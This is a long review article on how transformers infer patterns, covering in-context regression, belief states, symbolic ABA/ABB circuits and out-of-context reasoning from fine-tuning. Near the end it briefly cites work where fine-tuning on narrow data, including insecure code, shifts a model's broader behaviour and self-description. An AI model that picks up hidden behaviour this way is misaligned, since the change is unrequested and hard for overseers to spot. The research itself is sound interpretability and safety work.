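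In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can implement either method, then compared trained networks with both. On noiseless problems with eight inputs, the best-fitting method depended on the network's depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with λ = 0. When the team added noise, the λ that best described a large network was the one that is optimal under Bayesian theory.

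They also looked for the intermediate results that such a calculation would need. Probes recovered the combined products of inputs and outputs (the equivalent of Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ) from around layer 7 and the estimated weights from around layer 12, which is the order in which the formula would produce them. But gradient descent needs the same products, and the team didn't test whether changing these quantities changed the network's output.

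The dispute has continued. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which accounts for how the slope of the loss changes and so needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) found that gradient descent needed four steps to match a closed-form solution, which seems to be more steps than the known construction could fit into a transformer that small.

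These methods are hard to tell apart by their outputs because they all converge on the same line. The choice between them matters little to whether networks infer, since each one estimates an unseen function from the examples. This reasoning would not apply to a network that only recognises functions from its training.

### Choosing among memorised functions

The third account applies when training repeatedly uses a limited set of hidden functions. A network can then memorise the set and infer which function produced the examples in the prompt. Ideally, it averages the memorised functions, weighting each by exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is the sum of that function's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise.

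Suppose the memorised slopes are 1 and 4 and σ² is 0.25. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), slope 1 has a total squared error of 5 and slope 4 has 20, so their weights are *e*^−10 and *e*^−40. The network therefore uses slope 1 and predicts 3 for an input of 3, although the right answer is 6 and ridge regression gives about 5.7. Like the learner that knew only two coins, it can only choose among the hypotheses it already has.

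In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of functions in training. With up to about 64 functions, the network behaved like the memorising learner and did badly on new functions. As the number grew, it behaved more like ridge regression, which works for any linear function. Training on more examples of each function made the network more like the memorising learner when the number of functions was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when it was above.

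This is surprising, because the memorising learner has the lowest possible training loss however many functions there are. The network was learning to handle functions that training had never rewarded it for handling, even though this made its training loss somewhat higher. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold and bigger networks raised it, as we would expect if a limit on complexity was preventing memorisation.

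### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned that idea into a formula. They treat the network's output as a mixture of the memorising learner's predictions and those of a generalising learner that allows for every possible function. The log-odds in favour of the memorising learner are

γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − *C*,

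where *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising learner's training loss is, and *C* is a penalty for its extra complexity. The team estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each learner needs. The memorising learner has to store every training function, so *C* grows with their number.

Early in training, *N* is small and the penalty dominates, so the network generalises. Later the difference in loss can outweigh the penalty, and the network starts to memorise. This happens when *N* = (*C*/γΔ*L*)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, doubling *C* would make the network generalise for four times as long.

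The researchers fitted only three numbers for each kind of task: α, γ and one that scales the complexity penalty. The formula predicted the networks' outputs throughout training, including in runs not used for fitting. In linear regression it explained 97% of the variation on average. It also did well on a classification task and on one that involved predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reached a similar explanation using a different measure of complexity.

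This order is the reverse of grokking. Long training tends to favour memorisation here because it fits the training data better, whereas in grokking it had no lasting advantage on the training problems.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about networks trained on very many functions. In the urn task, even networks trained on many urns drifted slowly towards memorisation, which suggests that the threshold may partly depend on how long training lasts. Wurgaft and colleagues also reject the label "non-Bayesian", because generalising to new functions can be ideal for a learner that knows the training set, provided it also prefers simple solutions.

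The formula describes behaviour, not circuits, and it covers only tasks where two strategies compete. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) found four strategies in transformers trained on a limited set of Markov chains. Each strategy used either single symbols or pairs, and either retrieved similar chains from training or inferred the chain from the prompt alone. Chance can also matter, since Musat and colleagues found that in simplified transformers with several possible circuits for learning from the prompt, the random starting weights determined which one dominated.

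### Belief states in the residual stream

Some of the best evidence that networks represent hypotheses comes from hidden Markov models, machines that move between unseen states and emit symbols. One such machine emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the machine is in its cycle gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 1 and a 1/3 chance that it was the random digit. If the second symbol is also 1, the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

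A belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the hidden states. When the observer sees the symbol *x*, the belief state η becomes η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**), where *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state, or staying put, while emitting *x*. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

When a machine has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty that the machine is in a particular state. For some machines, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on the output of such a machine and found the same fractal on a plane within its 64-dimensional residual stream. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared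 when the team shuffled which belief state went with which input.

A network might produce such a pattern by storing only its next prediction. To rule this out, the team used a machine that emits two random digits and then their XOR. In this machine, many belief states lead to the same next prediction. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between belief states closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next predictions much less well (0.31). The network had kept information needed only for later predictions, spread over several layers. The final layer by itself didn't contain it.

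Attention processes all earlier positions at once, so it can't apply the update rule one symbol at a time. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) showed that attention heads instead perform a partial version of the update in parallel. They added this constraint to the equations for ideal prediction and could then predict the attention patterns and the shapes in the activations in detail.

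There is also causal evidence from *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which replaced a transformer's belief about one of two interacting agents with the belief a different sequence would have produced. The transformer's next prediction was then almost as close to the ideal prediction for the new belief as its normal predictions were to the ideal ones for its unaltered beliefs.

### Belief states in language models

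In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models by giving them sequences of 20,000 letters (for example, "F Q V F Q …") from 40 hidden Markov models. Nobody had trained the language models on these machines, so they had to work out both how each machine behaved and which state it was in. Late in the sequences, probes could recover the belief states with an *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer.

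The team then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. In the later layers, this moved the models' predictions close to those the new belief implied, whereas inserting a random belief did not. The effect might still come only from the part of the belief that determines the next letter. Some of the high probe scores are also less impressive because, for most of the machines, probes scored surprisingly well on activations from sequences with little or no memory.

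*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models. No single algorithm matched the language models throughout. A small transformer trained on one hidden Markov model used a simple method based on a window of recent symbols, and its output weights almost exactly matched the best linear predictor from the last eight symbols. Probes found information in the language models' earlier layers, but some of it had no effect on the output.

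Both sets of results can be right. When a machine's distant past has little influence on its present state, the last few symbols almost determine the belief state, so a network can approximate the belief without updating it step by step. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models Balcells and colleagues tested, typically predicted about as well as a method that uses the last three to five symbols. Testing machines in which old symbols keep their influence for longer would better distinguish the two explanations.

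### Whether language models update as a Bayesian would

A 2022 theory held that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian inference over tasks seen in training. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof covers an ideal predictor under particular assumptions, not arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Coin flips provide a simple test. The title of *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) states a favourable result, but later tests have been more mixed.

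*BayesBench* (2026) showed language models 100 flips of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, one flip at a time, and compared their predictions with (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), the correct prediction under a uniform prior. The models usually adjusted their predictions in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often became far too confident. The larger models' extreme predictions may partly reflect a different prior, since a learner doesn't have to start with a uniform one.

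Another test works for any prior. A Bayesian's current prediction should equal the average of its possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. After heads, heads, heads, tails, the learner with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 2/3. If the next flip is heads, its prediction will rise to 5/7, and if it is tails, it will fall to 4/7. The weighted average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found that language models violated this condition on several simple tasks and concluded that they aren't Bayesian in general.

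*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether written reasoning helps. In one task, models had to identify an invented type of protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave every probability they needed, so they had to weigh hypotheses but did not have to discover a rule. When they had to answer immediately, every model ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein, on average, than an ideal learner that chose its own experiments.

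When the models could reason in writing before answering, their probabilities were nearly exact, and most remaining mistakes were in arithmetic. In a harder version, where no formula gave the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but without a way to run one it made up the results or used crude approximations. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal learner.

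## Inferring an abstract pattern: ABA and ABB sequences

Some rules describe only how items relate to each other. In an ABA sequence the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. "Dog cat dog" and "seven blue seven" both follow ABA, although they share no words. To infer the pattern from examples, a learner has to ignore everything about the words except which ones are the same.

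In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used ABA and ABB patterns to look for abstract rule learning in seven-month-old infants, and others have cited the results as evidence that human thought works by manipulating symbols. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) defines an ABA sequence as one in which the first and second items differ and the first and third are equal. The definition doesn't depend on what the items are, so a learner that has the rule should be able to apply it to any items.

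### Two examples and an unfinished third

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave this task to Llama-3.1 70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One prompt has the lines "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", followed by the unfinished line "ks ^ ixe ^". The examples follow ABA, so the right continuation is "ks". If they had followed ABB, it would be "ixe".

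The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and never used the same token in two examples, so the model couldn't predict "ks" here from associations in its training text. An ordinary induction head wouldn't help either, because earlier copies of the last token, "^", were followed by other tokens ("ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe").

Llama was right on 95% of prompts. Repeating one of the two tokens in the last line at random would be right half the time.

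### Three kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the problem in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the third item of each example. They attend to the earlier item that is the same and copy its position in the example, but not the token itself. At the second "iac", they record that this item matches the first one. The team treats this record as the variable A.
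2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third item of each finished example, find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use this prediction to find the item that has the role of A in the last line. They attend to "ks" and copy it.

The token "ks" matters only in the last step. Until then, the same computation would work for any tokens.

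The last step depends on variable binding, which means keeping track of a variable's current value, as a computer program does after setting *x* to 5. It also involves indirection, because the model first works out which variable it needs and then looks up its value. Yang and colleagues assume that Llama binds a variable to a token by adding a vector for the variable to the residual stream at that token's position. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had earlier found a similar method, called binding IDs, in language models that had to remember which attribute belonged to which person or thing.

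### Separating a token from its role

An activation at the second "iac" could represent the token or its role. To tell these apart, the team wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles (separators omitted):

| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

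In both prompts, the examples end in the same tokens and the correct answer is the same. The researchers copied the activations at the third item of each example from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If those activations represented only the tokens, nothing should change. If they represented roles, the model should treat the examples as ABB and answer "ixe". This is a strict test because "ixe" is the wrong answer to both original prompts, so the patch can't produce it by copying the answer from the ABB prompt.

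The team tested the symbolic induction heads the same way, by patching the last position of the prompt. For the retrieval heads, they kept the rule and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished line, which changed the answer but not the role.

They measured each effect with a causal mediation score:

*s* = (ixe′ − ks′) − (ixe − ks)

Here "ixe" and "ks" stand for the raw scores that the model gives those tokens before converting them into probabilities, and the primes mark the scores after patching. Suppose "ks" normally scores 12 and "ixe" 9, and patching changes these to 11 and 10. Then *s* = (10 − 11) − (9 − 12) = 2. The patch has moved the model two points towards "ixe", but the model would still answer "ks". A positive score therefore shows that the patch pushed the model towards "ixe", but not necessarily far enough to change its answer.

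As the hypothesis predicted, patching roles had an effect in early layers at the third items and then in middle layers at the end of the prompt, and patching tokens did so in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. When the team patched one head at a time, fairly few heads scored higher than chance would explain.

### Attention, similarity and ablation

The heads' attention patterns also fit the account. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Symbolic induction heads attended from the end of the prompt to the third items. Retrieval heads attended to the token the model was about to write. The patterns for the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were clearer in the second example than in the first.

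The team then compared each group's outputs across prompts. A head that represents a role should produce similar outputs whenever the role is the same, even with different tokens, while a head that represents a token should do so whenever the token is the same. The table shows how strongly the observed similarities correlated with each prediction.

| Heads | Correlation with roles | Correlation with tokens |
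|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the abstraction heads also carried some information about the tokens. But a probe trained to read the role from these outputs was right 98.6% of the time on prompts made from entirely different tokens, and a probe for the symbolic induction heads was right 98.1% of the time. So the heads represent roles in a form shared across tokens. When Llama answered wrongly, the outputs of both groups matched the roles less well.

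Finally, the team removed heads in order of their mediation scores. For all three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect.

This shows that the model depends on the high-scoring heads, but losing the rule alone would not explain why accuracy fell to zero. Without the rule, the model could still answer "ks" or "ixe" and be right about half the time across ABA and ABB prompts. Removing so many important heads probably damaged other functions too. The patching results are better evidence for what the heads do, because patching changed the answer in a specific direction.

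### How the circuit relates to other heads and models

Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the induction heads that copy repeated sequences. Across all the heads in Llama, the scores for the two types were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.11). But the symbolic induction score correlated strongly (*r* = 0.86) with the score for function-vector heads, which Yin and Steinhardt found to matter most for tasks learned from examples. Yang and colleagues may therefore have explained part of how function-vector heads work, at least on this task.

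Symbolic induction heads also seem to find their matches differently from ordinary induction heads, which match on the previous token. Yang and colleagues used four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB to test whether symbolic heads match on the previous role. The symbolic heads seemed to depend more on the item's position in the example. To predict a third item, they would look up the role of the third item in earlier examples.

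The team looked for the same circuit in 12 other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models did the task almost perfectly when given ten examples, and had all three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did badly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. This fits the idea that the task depends on the circuit, although GPT-2 differs from the other families in many ways.

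Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families and found that they worked before the models were accurate. With one example, accuracy was 17%, but patching in activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised it to 88%. Patches at the induction stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common. The effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten, so extra examples may help mainly by strengthening a circuit that is already active.

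### Training small networks on varied data

Llama's training data are too large and mixed to show why it developed this circuit. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers only on identity rules and varied the data. Each prompt had one complete example followed by two new tokens, and the network had to supply the third. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, with the same attention patterns and patching effects as Llama's heads.

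Li and Webb then measured how far each network relied on an abstract role. They averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts to get a vector *e*ₐ, and did the same over ABB prompts to get *e*ᵦ. On a new ABA prompt, they replaced the activation *z* at that token with *z* − *e*ₐ + *e*ᵦ in every layer. This swaps the average contribution of one role for that of the other and keeps whatever is specific to the token. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires.

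| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Networks trained on very few prompts failed on new ones, so they had probably just memorised the answers.

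Tying tokens to roles is more revealing, because accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt stayed near its maximum throughout. If "iac" only ever appears as an A in training, a network can learn to repeat the first of the two new tokens whenever the third token is "iac", without comparing "iac" with any other token. Tests on prompts like those in training wouldn't reveal this shortcut.

To expose the shortcut, Li and Webb reversed the roles, so tokens that had always been A were now B and vice versa. When training had tied every token in a vocabulary of 100 to one role, the networks could no longer apply the rule. With a larger vocabulary, they handled the reversal well even when every token had been tied to one role, so networks don't always learn a shortcut that their training data permit.

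A possible reason is that shortcuts need more memory as the vocabulary grows. With 50 tokens, there are only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible ABA and ABB examples, so each would appear about 400 times in two million training prompts. A network could learn each one separately. With 500 tokens, there are 499,000 examples, each appearing about four times, and with 10,000 tokens, most never appear in training. Li and Webb describe the early solution as relying on simple token statistics, but they don't work out its mechanism.

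The result for the number of rules is harder to interpret, because the variety of rules may not be the only cause of the higher flip rate. The two rules were three items long, while the ten rules were five items long and included patterns with three different tokens, such as ABCBA. Longer patterns also allow more examples.

### A rule that arrives late

The low flip rates for small vocabularies were measured in networks that had just become accurate. When Li and Webb kept training these networks, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. This resembles grokking, except that the networks could already answer new prompts before the rise. The experiment that tied tokens to roles also appears to have used a vocabulary of 100 and two rules, but when no tokens were tied, its flip rate was 98% instead of 5%. The delayed rise may explain this difference, since the flip rate probably depends heavily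 on when in training it is measured.

A much smaller network, with two layers instead of twelve, skipped the early phase. With a vocabulary of 50, its flip rate was already 96% when it became accurate, compared with 0% for the larger network. The larger network became accurate much sooner, presumably because it had enough capacity to learn the shortcut. On this task, extra capacity made a network slower to rely on the rule.

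A network could have the rule and still show a low flip rate. If it compares the tokens at the end of the prompt, changing its activations at the third token would do nothing. The reversed-role test doesn't have this weakness, and the two measures mostly agree.

### Networks without the usual transformer parts

Attention looks well suited to this task. It compares tokens directly, and it separates the information used to choose a position from the information copied from it, which is already a kind of indirection. Li and Webb tested whether transformers need these features by removing them one at a time:

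- One version used separate MLP weights for each position, so the network couldn't automatically reuse what it had learned at one position elsewhere. Its flip rate was 100%.
- Another used the same vector for choosing positions and for copying information. Its flip rate was also 100%.
- A third replaced the usual way of comparing two positions with a small learned network. Its flip rate averaged about 90% and varied more between runs.

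They then trained a multilayer perceptron with no attention, which received the whole prompt as one vector. All five runs reached a flip rate of 100%. The network needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, and it failed the reversed-role test under similar conditions, when the vocabulary was small and many tokens were tied to roles.

This is good evidence that neither attention nor the other features Li and Webb removed are necessary for learning an abstract rule of this kind. However, the perceptron had an easy version of the problem, since each item always arrived in the same place. Nobody yet knows how the perceptron carries out the rule. It has no separate activation for the third token, so Li and Webb had to add the role vector to its entire hidden state. The high flip rate shows that the perceptron represents the rule in a similar way for different tokens, but it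 doesn't show that the perceptron has anything like a symbol abstraction head.

Li and Webb found much the same in a binding task. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the correct answer is "tall". The networks saw arbitrary tokens instead of these words and learned to give each pair a shared label, much like the binding IDs in language models. Swapping the labels made both the transformer and the perceptron answer with the other attribute every time. When each token could appear only as a name or only as an attribute, the transformer did so only 44% of the time.

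### Applying the rule by rotation

The small transformers infer the rule much as Llama does, but apply it differently. They store the two new tokens in separate parts of the residual stream at the last position, and the rule determines which one reaches the part that controls the output. Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads in these networks.

A two-dimensional version shows how this could work. Suppose the horizontal direction stores "ks", the vertical direction stores "ixe", and the output depends only on the vertical direction. Under ABB, the network leaves the vector unchanged and outputs "ixe". Under ABA, it rotates the vector by 90 degrees, which moves "ks" into the vertical direction, so it outputs "ks".

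Li and Webb inferred the rotation partly from the paths that activations followed from layer to layer. They also trained probes on prompts with one rule to detect whether the first new token was the answer. They then tested the probes on prompts with the other rule, where the other new token is the answer. Probes on the first five layers still tracked the token's role and were always wrong, while probes on the last five were always right. The network had therefore converted roles into an answer in the layers between. This evidence for the rotation is weaker than the evidence for the abstraction heads, because nobody has intervened on the rotation.

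Li and Webb suggest that networks may need more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, before they develop the other two kinds of head. This hasn't been tested, so they have explained the origin of only the first stage of Llama's circuit.

### Whether the variables are symbols

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". They thought this required symbols, and that a neural network could explain it only by implementing a symbol system. Others went further and argued that networks would need built-in mechanisms for processing symbols.

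Yang and colleagues think their results partly support both sides. Llama had no built-in symbol system beyond whatever attention provides, but it developed variables that keep the same form whatever their values and point to content stored elsewhere. In their view, networks can reason abstractly only because they learn to process symbols.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, make a broader case for symbolic structure. If a network just added its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. A network can avoid this by combining each word, or filler, with its role before adding. The formula is *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*, where *f*ᵢ is the filler's vector, *r*ᵢ is the role's vector, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. *W* and *b* only reshape the result. In a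 simple case with A = 1 and C = 3, CA becomes [3, 1] and AC becomes [1, 3], whereas plain addition gives 4 for both.

The team fitted this formula to the internal vectors of many networks, including seven language models. When they replaced the original vectors with the formula's, the networks' behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a word's role. When they changed "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for words in roles they had not filled in the data used to fit it. These results are strong evidence about how networks store structure, but they don't show what operations the networks perform on it.

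The reply is that a system we can describe in symbols need not be a symbol system. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, an essay defending the older neural-network tradition, argues that people and networks learn fallible, graded approximations of symbol systems. It notes that even adults may apply a newly taught rule systematically only 70–90% of the time. If so, Llama's 95% is no reason to think its variables are more symbolic than ours.

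Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, distinguish the problem a system solves from how it solves it. "Repeat the first item" can be the correct description of the problem even if the process inside only approximates that rule. They think networks probably fall somewhere between implementing symbol systems and working in a completely different way. They add that researchers still have no agreed account of when one kind of system implements another. The two camps overlap, since Taylor Webb, an author of this article, also co-wrote both studies of identity rules, and Thomas McCoy, another author, co-wrote the work on fillers and roles.

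Yang and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that Llama probably implements only an approximate version of their scheme, because its variables keep traces of the particular tokens. They suggest that these traces might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. If that is right, the model's mistakes should depend on which tokens the prompt contains, which would not happen in an exact symbol system.

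The dispute matters less for whether the network infers, because an inferential mechanism needs an operation that works across different contents, and approximate variables can provide one. Llama's circuit represents the evidence and the conclusion, and changing those representations changes the answer as predicted. The tokens are also about as arbitrary as possible. The circuit infers the pattern from examples in the prompt, so it performs induction at run time.

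### How much two patterns can show

The model has to use the examples to choose between only two hypotheses: the third item matches the first, or it matches the second. Li and Webb's main networks had seen both rules throughout training, so they had to recognise which one applied but never had to come up with a new rule. Llama had no such special training, but ordinary text contains many lists and tables whose lines repeat a format.

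The task also makes it hard to tell a variable from a position. A is always the first item in the unfinished line, so "the next item is A" and "copy the first item" give the same answer. Yang and colleagues describe the abstraction heads as copying positions. A pointer to a position works for any token, but it is more limited than a variable in algebra, which can appear anywhere in an expression.

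Yang and colleagues also tried two harder tasks. In one, the prompt showed letter strings such as "i j k" changing to "i j l", and Llama had to make the same kind of change to a new string. In the other, it had to continue word pairs that were either synonyms or antonyms. The same three stages appeared in the same order in both tasks. In the letter task, MLP layers seemed to compute the next or previous letter after the retrieval heads had fetched the original one, so the three kinds of head alone were no longer enough.

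However, the individual heads often differed. For synonyms and antonyms, the symbolic induction scores had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. Llama may therefore use the same general method for several kinds of pattern without a single mechanism that handles them all. Kumar and colleagues' fractured representations would look much like this, with separate parts performing similar functions for different content.

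## Inferring a hidden fact from scattered training documents

When Llama continues an ABA sequence, it can attend to the examples in its prompt. Researchers have also tested models without examples in the prompt. They fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) on thousands of short documents that each contain one clue. They then ask the model for the fact that explains all the clues, without showing it the documents again or letting it reason in writing.

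*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning isn't in the context window, the text available to the model. The reasoning may happen while the model processes the question or may already have happened during training. The term also covers combining two well-known facts to answer a question, but in that case the model already has both facts.

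### Locating an unnamed city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between named cities and places given code names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. One document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which only places the city somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows the options to the two points where two circles cross, and a third narrows them to one.

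The team used 5,045 documents for each of five hidden cities. They left out known cities within 2,000 km, so that the model couldn't get the location from a close neighbour, and added noise so that the distances wouldn't exactly match any it had memorised. The fine-tuned models correctly named the city behind a code name 56% of the time on average. The models could also use the answer to pick a typical food, giving the right option a probability of 57%, although the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The fine-tuning data contained no questions of either kind.

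### Functions and coins

In another task, each document gave the output of an unnamed function for one input, such as 6 for an input of 19. After training on many such documents, models could often write the function's definition, which in this example was "divide by 3 and round down". They also managed unusual functions such as *x* + 883, but struggled with more complex ones that combined multiplication and addition.

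The coin task required more data. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives about 70 heads in 100 flips, and an 80% coin gives about 80, but either count can easily be off by four or five. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that a learner needs at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90% confidence. The models weren't very accurate when asked for a coin's bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The team could tell from these probabilities which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Fine-tuning had therefore combined evidence from over a hundred documents.

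Models did worst when the hidden fact had no name. Each document showed one of two secret functions applied to three numbers, without naming the function. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but when asked which two functions they had seen, they did poorly, though still better than a baseline.

### Whether training or the trained network infers

A model could come to answer "Paris" in two ways. Training may have stored the conclusion in the weights, so that the network only has to recall it, which would be training-time induction. Or the weights may store the separate distances, and the network may combine them when someone asks, which would be run-time inference.

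Putting the clues in the prompt is one way to tell these apart. A network that can combine stored distances in a single pass should also be able to combine distances in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the documents in its prompt, and it essentially failed on the cities and coins tasks. They concluded that the models probably learn the hidden facts during fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for later models, because GPT-4 did better with clues in the prompt in preliminary tests.

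Another way is to examine what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning stored the separate distances, the change should affect the model differently when the prompt mentions Sydney than when it mentions Cairo. If fine-tuning stored only the conclusion, the effect can be much the same for both cities.

### The constant-vector explanation

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined the change in Gemma 3 12B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Besides using the city and function tasks, they trained the model to always choose the safe option, or always the risky one, and then asked it to describe its own attitude to risk.

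The team restricted the add-on to one layer and recorded the vector it contributed at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about naval history. Nearly all of these vectors lay along a single line, so in both texts the add-on changed an activation *h* to roughly *h* + *av*, where *v* is a fixed direction and only the amount *a* varied.

To test whether this vector was enough, the researchers replaced the add-on with a fixed vector added to the original model. On the function task, vectors extracted from the add-on worked, but less well and less consistently than the add-on. On the city, function and risk tasks, vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the add-on. This is good causal evidence that one vector can represent the conclusion.

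In the risk task, the team could also partly interpret the vector. When they converted the "safe" vector directly into tokens, the top results included "lowering", "cautious" and a Chinese word for "reduce". The vector for Tokyo gave nothing recognisable.

### How a vector can look like a reasoned conclusion

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the hidden concept and already has circuits that use it. Gemma knew about Tokyo before fine-tuning, including roughly how far it is from other cities. Suppose training adds a vector *v* at the code name. The loss is then

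*L*(*v*) = −Σ log P(*d*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ, *v*),

where *d*ᵢ is the distance to the known city *c*ᵢ. A vector that makes the code name work like "Seoul" would fit some of the distances fairly well and others badly. One that makes it work like "Tokyo" lowers every term at once, so gradient descent has a reason to move towards it.

Other circuits, such as those for food and language, use the same representation of Tokyo, so they also give answers about Tokyo, although training never rewarded those answers. The network infers the city from the distances during training and doesn't need to keep any of the distances afterwards. When it later answers a question about the city's food, it only has to get from the city to the food, though it seems to have reasoned through both steps.

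On this account, gradient descent performs something like abduction. It selects one of the model's existing concepts to explain the clues, without inventing a new kind of explanation. In the *Connecting the Dots* discussion on the Alignment Forum, one reader made a similar argument and called the word "reasoning" dubious here. That objection seems fair for the trained network, but training still produced a conclusion that no single document contained.

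The same explanation would help account for other surprising effects of fine-tuning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to give 19th-century bird names and began to act more generally as if it came from the 19th century. A vector for "the 19th century" would produce both behaviors. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended the single-vector analysis to models trained to write insecure code.

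### Limits of the explanation

The obvious way to compute the Tokyo vector is to subtract the model's activations for the code name from its activations for "Tokyo". Adding vectors computed this way worked in early layers, but training usually found very different ones. Different training runs also found different vectors for the same function. Many vectors can therefore have the same effect, and nobody has shown in detail how one of them connects a code name to a concept.

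For cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vectors trained from scratch only at the code name, rather than throughout the text. This placement gives the model information about where to apply the conclusion.

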